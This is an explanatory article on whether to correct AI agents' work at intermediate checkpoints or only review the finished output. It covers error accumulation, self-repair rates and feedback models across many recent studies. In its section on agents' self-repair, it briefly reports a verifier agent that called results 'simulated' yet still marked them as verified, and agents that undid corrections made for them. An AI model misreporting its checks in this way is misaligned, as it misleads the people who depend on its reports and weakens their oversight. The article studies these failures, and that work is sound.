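# Correcting AI Work at Intermediate Checkpoints or Reviewing Only the Finished Output: Effects on Error Accumulation

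## Two ways of reviewing work that an AI does in stages

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching, reading, writing or running code, and uses the results of earlier steps in later ones. On a long task, the agent produces the work in pieces called *stages*, such as one section of a report, one module of a program or one action on a website. The *partial deliverable* is everything the agent has produced up to a given stage. A person or an automated checker can correct the partial deliverable while the agent is still working (*intermediate correction*) or inspect only the finished work (*final-output review*).

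The choice between reviewing work at checkpoints and reviewing only the finished output mattered little when agents worked for seconds at a time, and most of their work is still short. Anthropic puts the median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, at around 45 seconds. But The Decoder reports from the same data that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives an agent up to four hours for a single stage. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help.

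Commercial products mostly leave checking to the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried the 2025 versions of nine agent systems and found that most ran every step before the user confirmed anything. Some could pause midway, but they did so because they lacked a password or payment details, and such a pause doesn't help the user judge whether the work so far is right. Report-writing agents follow the same pattern. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InterDeepResearch*, interviewed eight frequent users, one of whom described watching the research drift from expectations with no way to correct it. Users had to wait for the finished report and then send a follow-up request, which started another long cycle.

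### A ten-section report with a mistake in section 2

Suppose a city's transport office asks an agent for a ten-section report on whether electric or diesel buses would cost the city less over the twelve years it keeps a bus. Section 1 gives the background and is fine. In section 2, which sets out the question, the agent takes "cost" to mean purchase price. It then works competently on the wrong question. It collects list prices in section 3, compares models and suppliers by price in sections 4 to 9, and recommends diesel in section 10 because diesel buses are cheaper to buy. The report hardly mentions fuel, electricity or repairs.

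Without review, the office receives this report and acts on it. The misreading is now a *residual error*, one still present when the work is released. The agent could notice the problem itself, but evidence from coding gives little reason to count on that. Wang and colleagues had ten agents extend software features in stages, each building on its own earlier code, without telling them about failed tests. At least one stage failed in 525 runs, and only 14 of those runs ended with a fully working feature.

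Under final-output review, someone at the office reads all ten sections, sees that the running costs are missing and sends the report back with a comment. That comment is *feedback*, which can be more or less informative. Wang and colleagues distinguish a user who explains how to fix a failed stage, one who points out what fails, one who reports only pass or fail, and one who says nothing. *Revision* is the reworking that follows from the feedback. A full revision of the bus report covers nine sections, because the agent based the question for sections 3 to 10 on section 2. Rewriting only section 2 and the recommendation would take less work, but the conclusion would then be about lifetime cost while the tables behind it were about purchase price.

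Now suppose the office sets three *checkpoints*, after sections 3, 6 and 9, where a reviewer inspects the work and may correct it before the agent continues. After section 3, the reviewer compares section 2 with the brief and finds the misreading. The agent rewrites two sections, then writes the other seven with the right question in mind. If the reviewer skims and misses the mistake, they can still catch it after section 6, but the agent will then have five sections to rewrite. Nobody reads section 10 under this plan, so any mistake the agent makes there will remain.

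| | No review | Final-output review | Checkpoints after sections 3, 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later sections resting on the misreading when feedback arrives | No feedback | 8 | 1 |
| Sections rewritten | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Sections read by the reviewer | 0 | 10, or 20 with a second reading after revision | 18 if the reviewer rereads from the start each time, 9 if not |
| Misreading in the released report | Yes | No, if the revision is complete | No |

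Both arrangements therefore include revision, but they differ in when the feedback arrives and how much work already rests on the mistake by then. Early feedback can also guide the remaining stages, which feedback after the last stage cannot do. In the formal model in Luo and Ding's *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), a "revision operator" turns a draft and the feedback on it into a revised draft, and the agent keeps the feedback in memory and draws on it in every later stage. An office can use both arrangements, and Luo and Ding note that a schedule may place its last check on the finished work.

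### Wrong figures and wrong questions

The mistake in the bus report is *misread intent*, because the agent answered a question nobody had asked. An *execution error* is a fault in carrying out the right task, such as a wrong figure, and needs a different kind of check.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an execution error by an agent that had to calculate the average error of Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. While repairing an earlier bug, the agent updated only half of the formula, so it divided by the number of latitudes instead of the number of longitudes. This made every absolute error too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The only figure the task required, the error in a five-day forecast of the height of a pressure level, came out at 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. The comparison with a rival forecast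 still looked right because the factor cancels out in ratios and percentages, and the agent missed the mistake when it reviewed its own work. Anyone who redid the calculation would have found it, even without knowing what the client wanted.

Recalculating the prices in the bus report would not expose the misreading, because every price may be correct. The reviewer has to know what the office meant, and the office may never have written it down in full. In Luo and Ding's model, the person has a complete specification in mind, but the agent receives only an initial description. The rest would take too much effort to spell out or depends on expertise that the agent cannot easily infer. One of their experiments produced a real misreading of this kind. An agent received the title and abstract of a scientific paper and wrote the paper's related-work section in ten paragraphs. In one case the paper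 dealt with an existing "reconstruction attack", a method for recovering the data on which a model was trained. The unreviewed draft described a new attack instead and left out the central theoretical argument.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists misunderstood constraints and drift away from the goal separately from errors of calculation and extraction. The distinction is not always clear in practice. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more than the alternative but had better transport connections, and participants had trouble deciding whether anything had gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues also argue, partly from earlier work, that early errors often come from badly communicated goals rather than faulty execution. If that holds generally, a reviewer at an early checkpoint should spend more time checking whether the agent is doing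 the right task than checking its calculations.

### Local and inherited errors

How far an error spreads is a separate question from what kind of error it is. Suppose the bus report answers the right question, but the agent misstates the average age of the present fleet in section 4. If no later section uses that number, the error is local, and correcting it takes one line whether someone finds it immediately or at the end. If the agent also misstates how far a bus travels in a year and uses that distance to calculate fuel costs in section 7, the fuel costs are an *inherited error*, a mistake in a later stage caused by building on a mistake in an earlier one. Misread intent can also stay local, for example when the agent writes one summary for engineers but the office wanted it written for councillors.

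*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, has a usable test for whether a later mistake is inherited from an earlier one. The later step must be reasonable in itself, it must actually use the faulty earlier result, and correcting that result would probably make the later answer right or nearly right. Many real failures are only partly inherited. Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of failed later stages to defects left over from earlier ones. Those defects fully explained the failure in 47.1% of failed later stages and partly explained it in another 25.9%, where an early correction would have removed one cause and left another.

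Inherited errors are difficult for a reviewer because they can surface far from their source, often without warning. *SHIELDA* (2025) describes an agent whose image detector mistook a tomato for an apple. The planning component then acted on the wrong object, and nothing signalled a failure. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses, the median path from an error's origin to its visible symptom had five recorded hops. In one collection of logs, misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface and fabricated facts took 5, though these medians rest on only 10 and 25 cases respectively. A reviewer of the finished bus report might likewise first notice an odd recommendation and have to work backwards to section 2.

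Local errors give much less reason to interrupt the work. In two trials from the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants downloaded the finished document and fixed it by hand because the errors were minor and unlikely to affect anything else. Finished research reports seem to contain many such errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces 84.7% of the confirmed errors in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q system to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. A bad citation normally damages only the claim it is attached to. In another system, MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors, and much of the rest was passed up from other agents without being stopped.

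### Four quantities that need not agree

Whether a midway check is worthwhile depends on what one measures. *Final quality* is how well the released work serves the person who asked for it. The number of *residual errors* is a narrower measure. For example, a report on lifetime costs with three wrong dates is more useful to the transport office than a flawless report on purchase prices. *Reviewer time* covers reading, finding the source of a problem and writing feedback. *Redone work* is what the agent has to produce again, including the added waiting and computing costs.

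In the bus example, how the two ways of reviewing compare depends on whether the agent makes the early mistake. If it reads the brief correctly and makes no other errors, nothing needs rewriting either way, but a reviewer of the final output reads ten sections, while one who starts from the beginning at each checkpoint reads eighteen. If the agent misreads the brief, checkpoints save rewriting seven sections. They may also save reading, because a careful reviewer who checks only the final output will want to reread the report after nine of its sections have changed.

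The measures also conflict in experiments. In Luo and Ding's related-work task, checks after paragraphs 7, 8 and 9 gave the reviewer about three and a half times as much to read as checks after paragraphs 1, 2 and 3 (1,797 tokens, or word pieces, against 511). Mean quality on a ten-point scale was 5.05 for the late checks and 4.86 for the early ones, a small difference given standard errors of 0.12 and 0.18. Drafts without any check scored 3.93 and required no reading. These figures give some indication of how much more reading late checks require, but language models served as writer, reviewer and judge, and none of the schedules consisted of a single review at the end.

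*IDRBench* (2026) compares reports that seven models wrote alone with reports they wrote when they could ask for guidance along the way. With guidance, all seven produced reports closer to what the user wanted, but costs rose. A large gain from feedback does not indicate a good final report. Llama-4-Maverick improved the most, by 10.96 points, but still finished last with 65.78.

Midway checks can also change how people spend their time. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants spent more time on confirmations when they checked midway, but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo its steps. A total in seconds counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of close reading. An office with one overworked expert and cheap computing might reasonably accept more rewriting in exchange for fewer interruptions.

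## How errors build up from one stage to the next

Whether the transport office should interrupt its agent depends partly on how likely the report is to contain a mistake by the time the agent reaches a given section. Two simple models give very different estimates, mainly because the agent can repair its own mistakes in only one of them.

### Without repair, success rates multiply

Let *p* be the *per-step success rate*, the probability that the agent gets a step right given that it got all the earlier ones right. If *p* is the same at every step, the probability of getting *n* steps in a row right is *p*ⁿ. An agent that writes each section correctly with probability 0.9 therefore has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 chance of getting a whole ten-section report right. To have a 0.9 chance, it would need a probability of about 0.99 per section.

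This holds even if the sections aren't independent, because *p* applies only to sections whose predecessors are correct. But the formula does assume that mistakes are permanent. If the agent gets section 4 wrong, then notices and fixes it while writing section 6, the formula still counts the report as a failure.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. If the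 failure rate were constant, the 80% figure would be about 19 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data, and the model would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord takes the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly in the same tests. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at going back to fix a part that failed. But Ord points out that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar curve even if nobody fixed anything.

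### With repair, the decline levels off

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat a chain of reasoning as being in one of two states after each step: either it is valid or it contains an unresolved error. A valid chain breaks with probability α, and a broken one returns to validity with probability β. Gan and colleagues let both probabilities vary from step to step and use them to train a model that scores reasoning. With constant values, the same idea gives a simple formula for work done in stages:

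p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α) + (1 − p_{t−1})β

Here p_t is the probability that the work contains no unresolved error after stage *t*, starting from p_0 = 1. The first term covers work that was right and stays right, and the second covers wrong work that the agent repairs. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the probability is 0.9 after one stage and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 after two. It then approaches β/(α + β), or about 0.67, where the agent breaks correct work as often as it repairs wrong work. Setting β to zero gives the product formula again.

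| Stages completed | No repair (β = 0) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Checkpoints help less when the agent repairs its own errors. Suppose a reviewer removes every error made so far once section 5 of the bus report is finished, and nobody looks again. If the agent never repairs anything, the chance of a correct final report rises from 0.35 to 0.59. If it repairs errors with β = 0.2, the chance rises only from 0.68 to 0.72, because the agent would have fixed many of those errors anyway and still has five sections where it can make new ones.

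A perfect review after section 10 would bring the probability to 1 in either case, so the benefit of checking midway is that the agent builds less work on a mistake. Without repair, the agent finishes an average of 4.1 of the ten sections while an error is unresolved, and a perfect check after section 5 lowers that to 2.6. With β = 0.2, the same check helps less, lowering the average from 2.6 to 2.0.

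Both formulas treat the work as either right or wrong, which makes repair look easier than it is. If an agent corrects a figure but leaves the inherited errors in place, the report is still wrong. The value of β is probably also lower for misread intent than for execution errors, which are more likely to clash with other figures. Neither formula covers *intent drift*, the growing gap between the work and what the person wants. Luo and Ding model this drift as a variance that grows while the agent works unguided.

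### How often agents repair their own mistakes

To measure repair, researchers need a definition of error that includes errors an agent later recovers from. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if the agent committed to a decision, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it sent the task away from any path that could still solve it. A run with such an error can still succeed if a later step offsets it.

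Agents often recover from errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that they did so for 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%, on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. The median recovery took two steps for each model, although some took as many as 78. The 54.8% includes recoveries at any later point in a run, so it can't be used as β, which is a probability per stage. The timing also suggests that β isn't constant, since agents seem much more likely to fix a mistake immediately than later.

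Coding agents also often recover from errors. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. While recovery was still possible, they responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after an error became unrecoverable.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, found that most corrections last. On test cases with a known fix, every model kept between 67% and 100% of its corrections to the end of the run. But in 20 of 180 runs, the agent at least once undid a correction that the surrounding software had made for it. Agents could presumably also undo a correction that a reviewer made at a checkpoint. Weaker models also needed more agent calls to recover. Counting failed attempts, one complete recovery took 21 calls with GPT-6.1-sol and 415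 with Llama-3.3-70B.

Agents do much worse when they start from work that has already gone wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-using agents took over partway through their own failed runs, with no warning that anything was wrong. No agent recognised the error in more than 44% of its runs, and the pass rate was only slightly higher when the agent did (15.6%) than when it didn't (12.2%). Agents often identified a problem but left the affected work unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. Errors were harder to diagnose once the screenshot of the original mistake had dropped out of the context window, the material that a model can take in at one time.

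In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In one run, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response completely removed the faulty state. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief. A language model annotated these runs, and nobody has yet checked a sample of its annotations against human judgements.

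These low repair rates don't contradict the 54.8%, because both studies began with failures and so left out most errors that agents had fixed. Together, the results suggest that agents correct many mistakes within a step or two but seldom correct those that remain longer. This restores some of the case for checkpoints, because a reviewer who arrives a few stages after a mistake will mostly find errors that the agent was not going to fix by itself.

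### DELEGATE-52: damage over twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft, April 2026) measured how much damage builds up in a document when nobody checks the edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

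Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into a file for each category of expense. A separate session then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference counts as damage and nobody has to write a reference answer. Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each domain that compares the two versions part by part. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 can lower the score severely, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect.

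Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and the models lost an average of 50% of the content. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25%. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues set a score of 98 as the threshold for being ready for delegated work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

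| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

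The strongest models rarely damaged documents at a constant rate, which would have meant losing about 1.4% in each of 20 interactions to reach a total loss of 25% (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75). Models preserved the document almost perfectly in some round trips and lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few others. These large losses made up 81% to 97% of the total damage, depending on the model. About 62% of Gemini's runs had no such loss, so most of its damage was concentrated in the remaining runs.

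A reviewer therefore learns little about the next edit from seeing one flawless edit. Someone who inspects a couple of edits out of twenty may well find nothing wrong and conclude that the document is safe. Comparing the document before and after every edit would be more likely to catch the harmful one.

Even the average rate wasn't constant. The three strongest models lost about 2.5% per interaction over the first two interactions and 0.4% over the last two. Repeated tasks probably explain part of this drop, because most environments had fewer than ten tasks and the models had to repeat some. In a separate comparison, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated a single edit and its inverse ten times, but 67% when the edits varied. An agent that writes ten different sections is therefore unlikely to benefit much from repetition.

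When Laban and colleagues let four OpenAI models read files, write files and run code, final scores were about six points lower on average than without these tools, and three points lower for GPT 5.4. The surrounding software was basic, however, and a better-designed agent might do more with the same tools. GPT 5.4 also did much worse on longer documents, finishing with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Over 100 interactions its score fell to 58.7 and had still not levelled off.

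Short trials can hide these effects. Removing the unneeded documents raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after twenty. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart at the end. An office that tests an agent on one or two sections may therefore learn little about how it will perform on a whole report.

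In DELEGATE-52, each session starts with the latest version of the document and no memory of earlier ones, so a model has little chance of noticing and repairing an earlier error, such as a changed amount in the ledger. An agent with access to earlier versions might repair more. Wrong content is also harder for people to notice than missing content, which can make a document visibly shorter. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but in the two Claude 4.6 models, missing content accounted for only 22% to 27% of the damage, and the rest was wrong content.

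The 25% figure may be too high for current models. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that.

### Whether the failure rate changes on longer tasks

Both formulas used constant probabilities, and other measurements are mixed on whether that is reasonable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, even when the model already had the plan and all the knowledge it needed. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering were less prone to this, but larger models were not. Where this effect exists, removing a mistake from the context early may also prevent new ones, a benefit that the product formula leaves out. Adding a comment below the mistake would not have this benefit,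 because the mistake would stay in the context.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also reports a decline in average accuracy, from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This evidence is weaker because the tasks were synthetic and most of the models were old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Lower accuracy late in a run also doesn't prove that the agent makes new mistakes more often. In one task the agent tracked account balances, so a single mistake could make later balances wrong even if every later calculation was done properly. The paper's forecasts for longer tasks don't follow from the product formula. At the average success rate of 0.61 per step, the formula gives about a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the paper projects 42%.

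By contrast, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found in *APIFlow-Bench* that models completed long tasks far more often than the product formula predicts. They tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, in which an agent sends requests to other software and uses the replies. Each subtask also existed as a separate task, so they could multiply the separate success rates and compare the product with the actual success rate. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models completed 74.4%. Both figures leave out two chains that no model passed, and including those lowers the actual success rate to 60.9%.

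Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked only the last subtask and the earlier results it depended on, so errors elsewhere did not count. The product formula is stricter because it requires every part to be right. Wan and colleagues also suggest that failures cluster, because a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones.

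A mixture of easy and hard tasks can have a similar effect, as Ord notes. Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.99 per step on half of its tasks and 0.81 on the other half. If every step had the average rate of 0.9, the agent would complete 35% of ten-step tasks. With the mixture, it would complete 90% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. The failure rate per step would appear to fall as tasks got longer, although it is constant within every task. Wan and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating their prediction separately for each model and setting.

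How quickly success declines as tasks get longer also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished ones. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for those that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for those that take two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An office would therefore get a better estimate of how quickly its own agent goes wrong by testing it on complete reports of the kind it needs than by multiplying a coding benchmark's success rate across stages.

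The failures in Wan and colleagues' longest chains also show that errors can first appear at the end. Excluding chains that no model passed, 77% of the failed runs did all the required work correctly and went wrong only in the final answer, for instance by leaving out a field. No checkpoint before the last stage could have caught these errors. Nearly all of them came from two of the nine settings, so the share may be much lower elsewhere.

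## How feedback on a partial result changes later stages

A reviewer who stops the agent after section 3 of the bus report can correct the existing sections and also influence the seven the agent hasn't written yet. Luo and Ding describe both effects in one formal model.

### Feedback, revision and memory

In the model, θ (theta) is the full specification, which only the office knows. D is the agent's initial context, which includes the brief and any examples, data and tools. For each stage t, θ implies a requirement Z_t, the ideal version of that stage. The agent's draft is its best guess at Z_t. In the bus report, Z_2 is a question about lifetime cost, but the agent drafts one about purchase price.

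At a checkpoint after stage *s*, the reviewer compares the work so far with θ and returns feedback:

Y_s = O_s(θ, current work)

Luo and Ding call O_s the feedback operator. The feedback may be a comment, a corrected passage or a test result. It depends on the draft as well as on θ, so it can include things the office never thought to put in the brief. For example, few people would write "cost does not mean purchase price" in a brief before seeing a section that assumes it does.

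The agent then applies the revision operator, R_s, to the feedback, Y_s, and the current work. This produces a new version of every stage from 1 to *s*. At a checkpoint after section 6, for example, the agent may rewrite sections that the reviewer approved after section 3. The agent also adds Y_s to a memory, M_s, which holds all the feedback so far. After a checkpoint at section 3, it can draw on the brief, the revised sections 1 to 3 and this memory to write section 4. For section 5, it also has its own unreviewed draft of section 4. Any sections after the last checkpoint stay as the agent first wrote them.

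### Three routes to later sections

Suppose the reviewer says after section 3 that the report should cover everything the city pays over twelve years, and that the depots have no chargers yet. This comment can affect later sections through the corrected text, the agent's memory of the comment and a change of plan.

The agent corrects the text by restating the question in section 2 and adding energy use and repair intervals to the table of buses in section 3. It then uses the figures from that table to calculate fuel and electricity costs in section 7. This would work even if the agent had forgotten the comment or a different agent had taken over at section 4.

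The comment about chargers doesn't belong in section 2 or 3, so the corrected text might not mention them. When the agent adds up the cost of new equipment in section 8, it will include the chargers only if it still has the comment. Luo and Ding's agent never loses feedback, but real agents can. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) points out that agents automatically summarise and clear long conversations, and that the summaries often omit things the user needs.

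The plan also has to change, because the agent intended to compare models and suppliers by price in sections 4 to 9. If the agent keeps that outline, the report may define cost correctly but still have no section on repairs. Luo and Ding's model has no separate term for a plan, so a new outline would have to be part of the revised work or the feedback. In the failed runs discussed earlier, by contrast, agents typically made a new plan but kept the mistaken belief behind the old one.

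Zhuang and colleagues built a review page where users can work directly on an agent's plan and memory. The plan appears as a list of steps that users can edit before the agent starts. In one demonstration, the user added an instruction to save a model every ten rounds of training, and the agent carried out the changed plan. In another, the user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in one email and explained why. The software saved the reason to a file, and the agent wrote its next email in the same style. These demonstrations show that feedback through either the plan or the memory can change later work, but Zhuang and colleagues did not run a user study to measure how reliably it does.

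None of the three routes is available for a correction made after section 10. No later section remains to build on the corrected text or draw on the comment, and the agent has already carried out its plan. The agent can still revise all ten sections, but the routes become available again only if it rewrites the report in order from section 2, so that each new section can build on the one before. A saved comment could still help with the office's next report.

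### What the model leaves out

To calculate how much a check helps, Luo and Ding assume that, given everything the agent knew at the last check, what the person wants from a later stage does not depend on the drafts the agent has written since. The agent therefore learns nothing new about the requirement from its unreviewed drafts. If the last check came after section 3, the agent's best guess for section 7 is the one it could have made then, and the expected squared error of that guess is the variance that remained in the requirement after that check.

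Luo and Ding further assume that this variance depends only on the number of stages since the last check and grows with it. In their simplest example, the requirement changes by a random step of variance σ² between one stage and the next. Section 7 then has an expected error of 4σ² if the last check came after section 3, and 7σ² if there was no check. Review and revision reduce the error of every section they cover to a fixed share of what it would have been, the *revision factor* κ. With κ = 0.2, the formula gives these errors for a ten-section report:

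| Expected squared error, in units of σ² | Sections 1–5 | Sections 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| One check after section 5 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| One check after section 10 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Checks after sections 5 and 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The check after section 5 lowers the error in the later sections from 40 to 15, although nobody reads those sections. A single final review still gives a lower total error, because it covers all ten sections. These totals do not include the reviewer's time or the work of rewriting.

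In this model, a section goes wrong only because the agent is unsure what the office wants. If the agent misstates the yearly distance in section 4, that doesn't affect the fuel costs in section 7, because an agent that always makes the best possible guess isn't misled by its own drafts. Real agents reuse the wrong number, much like the coding agents in Wang and colleagues' tests, which built on their own earlier defects.

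In the model, only the remembered feedback improves later drafts. The agent produces the corrected text from that feedback and its earlier drafts, so an ideal agent with a complete memory would learn nothing from it. The corrected text probably matters more for real agents, because they forget comments and copy the text in front of them.

The assumption can also fail when requirements depend on earlier drafts. If the agent has already covered repairs in section 5, the office won't want them again in section 6. This could not happen in Luo and Ding's writing experiment, where the specification was a section of an already published paper.

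The table leaves out inherited errors, which makes an early check look less useful than it is. It also assumes that the agent remembers and applies all feedback, which has the opposite effect. So although the table shows how feedback can reduce uncertainty about intent, an office can't use it to predict the number of mistakes in a report.

### How people revise AI output

People mostly tell the agent what to change and let it do the rewriting. *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) analysed 769 task records from 56 people who used agents while developing a language model of that name. In the 627 tasks where the fate of the agent's main output was known, people discarded 1.0% of the outputs and took only ideas from another 3.2%, while 354 (56.5%) were substantively revised. The AI made the revisions after human feedback in 75.4% of those 354 tasks, and a person edited the output directly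 in 19.2%.

Guo and colleagues also asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. Of the 588 difficulties reported, the agent recovered by itself in 23.0%, and human intervention moved the work forward in 76.0%. People mostly helped by adding context or clarifying the requirements (35.2% of difficulties), or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). They rarely edited part of the work (3.2%) or took it over (0.7%).

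A person who edits the text directly may fix the current section faster, but the edit doesn't necessarily show the agent the reason for the change. If someone at the transport office adds charging costs to section 3 without explaining why, the agent may leave them out of section 8. The AgentClick software saves a preference from an edit only if the user states a reason.

In the Atria Dawn project, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 among 22 participants between early August and early September 2026, so each comment affected more work. A useful comment could improve more of the later work, but one that the agent misunderstood could do more damage before anyone noticed. What an agent learned from a failed run stayed in that session or its records, and people had to diagnose similar problems again in later tasks.

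These figures come from people who were building an AI model and used agents in nearly all their tasks, so the figures may not apply to a transport office. The answers about difficulties depend on memory, and people may remember the problems they solved better than those the agent quietly fixed. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they determined who revised each output, and they don't separate revisions made midway through a task from revisions of finished work.

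In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) recorded revisions as thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini models to write a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents. The scientists produced 104 versions in about 46.5 hours. They used AI-generated revisions three times as often as manual ones, but the AI supplied only about a quarter of the revised content, so counting revisions alone can overstate how much of the rewriting an AI does.

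The scientists also corrected the plan before the assistant wrote the report. The assistant proposed an outline of 798 words, and eight scientists expanded it to 2,107 words over 16 versions. This took just over five hours, or 11% of the total time. The assistant then wrote all six sections from the corrected outline.

Even with the better outline, the sections grew from 3,475 words to 8,269 as the scientists worked on them. The introduction hardly changed in length, but the section on evidence for a slowdown of the currents went through 30 versions and more than tripled. Correcting a plan early evidently doesn't remove the need for expert work on the text. Buck and colleagues had no comparison group that started from the original outline, so it is unknown how much later work the correction saved.

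### Incomplete corrections and new mistakes

An agent may receive correct feedback and still fail to fix the problem. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how often this happens. They had a model insert errors into a different, strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback.

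| Feedback on the answer | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve it | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even with an explanation of how to fix the error, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, left about one in five uncorrected. It also gained much more from specific feedback than Gemini did. Luo and Ding's κ is a single constant that measures squared error, so it can't be calculated from these percentages. But the results suggest that it would depend heavily on the agent and on how precisely the reviewer writes. Vague comments after section 3 of the bus report could lose much of the benefit of checking early.

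Feedback from real conversations was harder to apply. Gemini resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it. These figures are less reliable than those for the inserted errors. Another model judged whether each issue was resolved, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 for the real conversations, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

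It is harder to tell how often a revision fixes one thing and breaks another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators could not rule out new errors, because the answers were detailed and covered many fields. Buck and colleagues occasionally saw their assistant hallucinate while reconciling reference numbers. In the weather-forecasting case described earlier, the agent introduced its wrong formula while fixing another bug.

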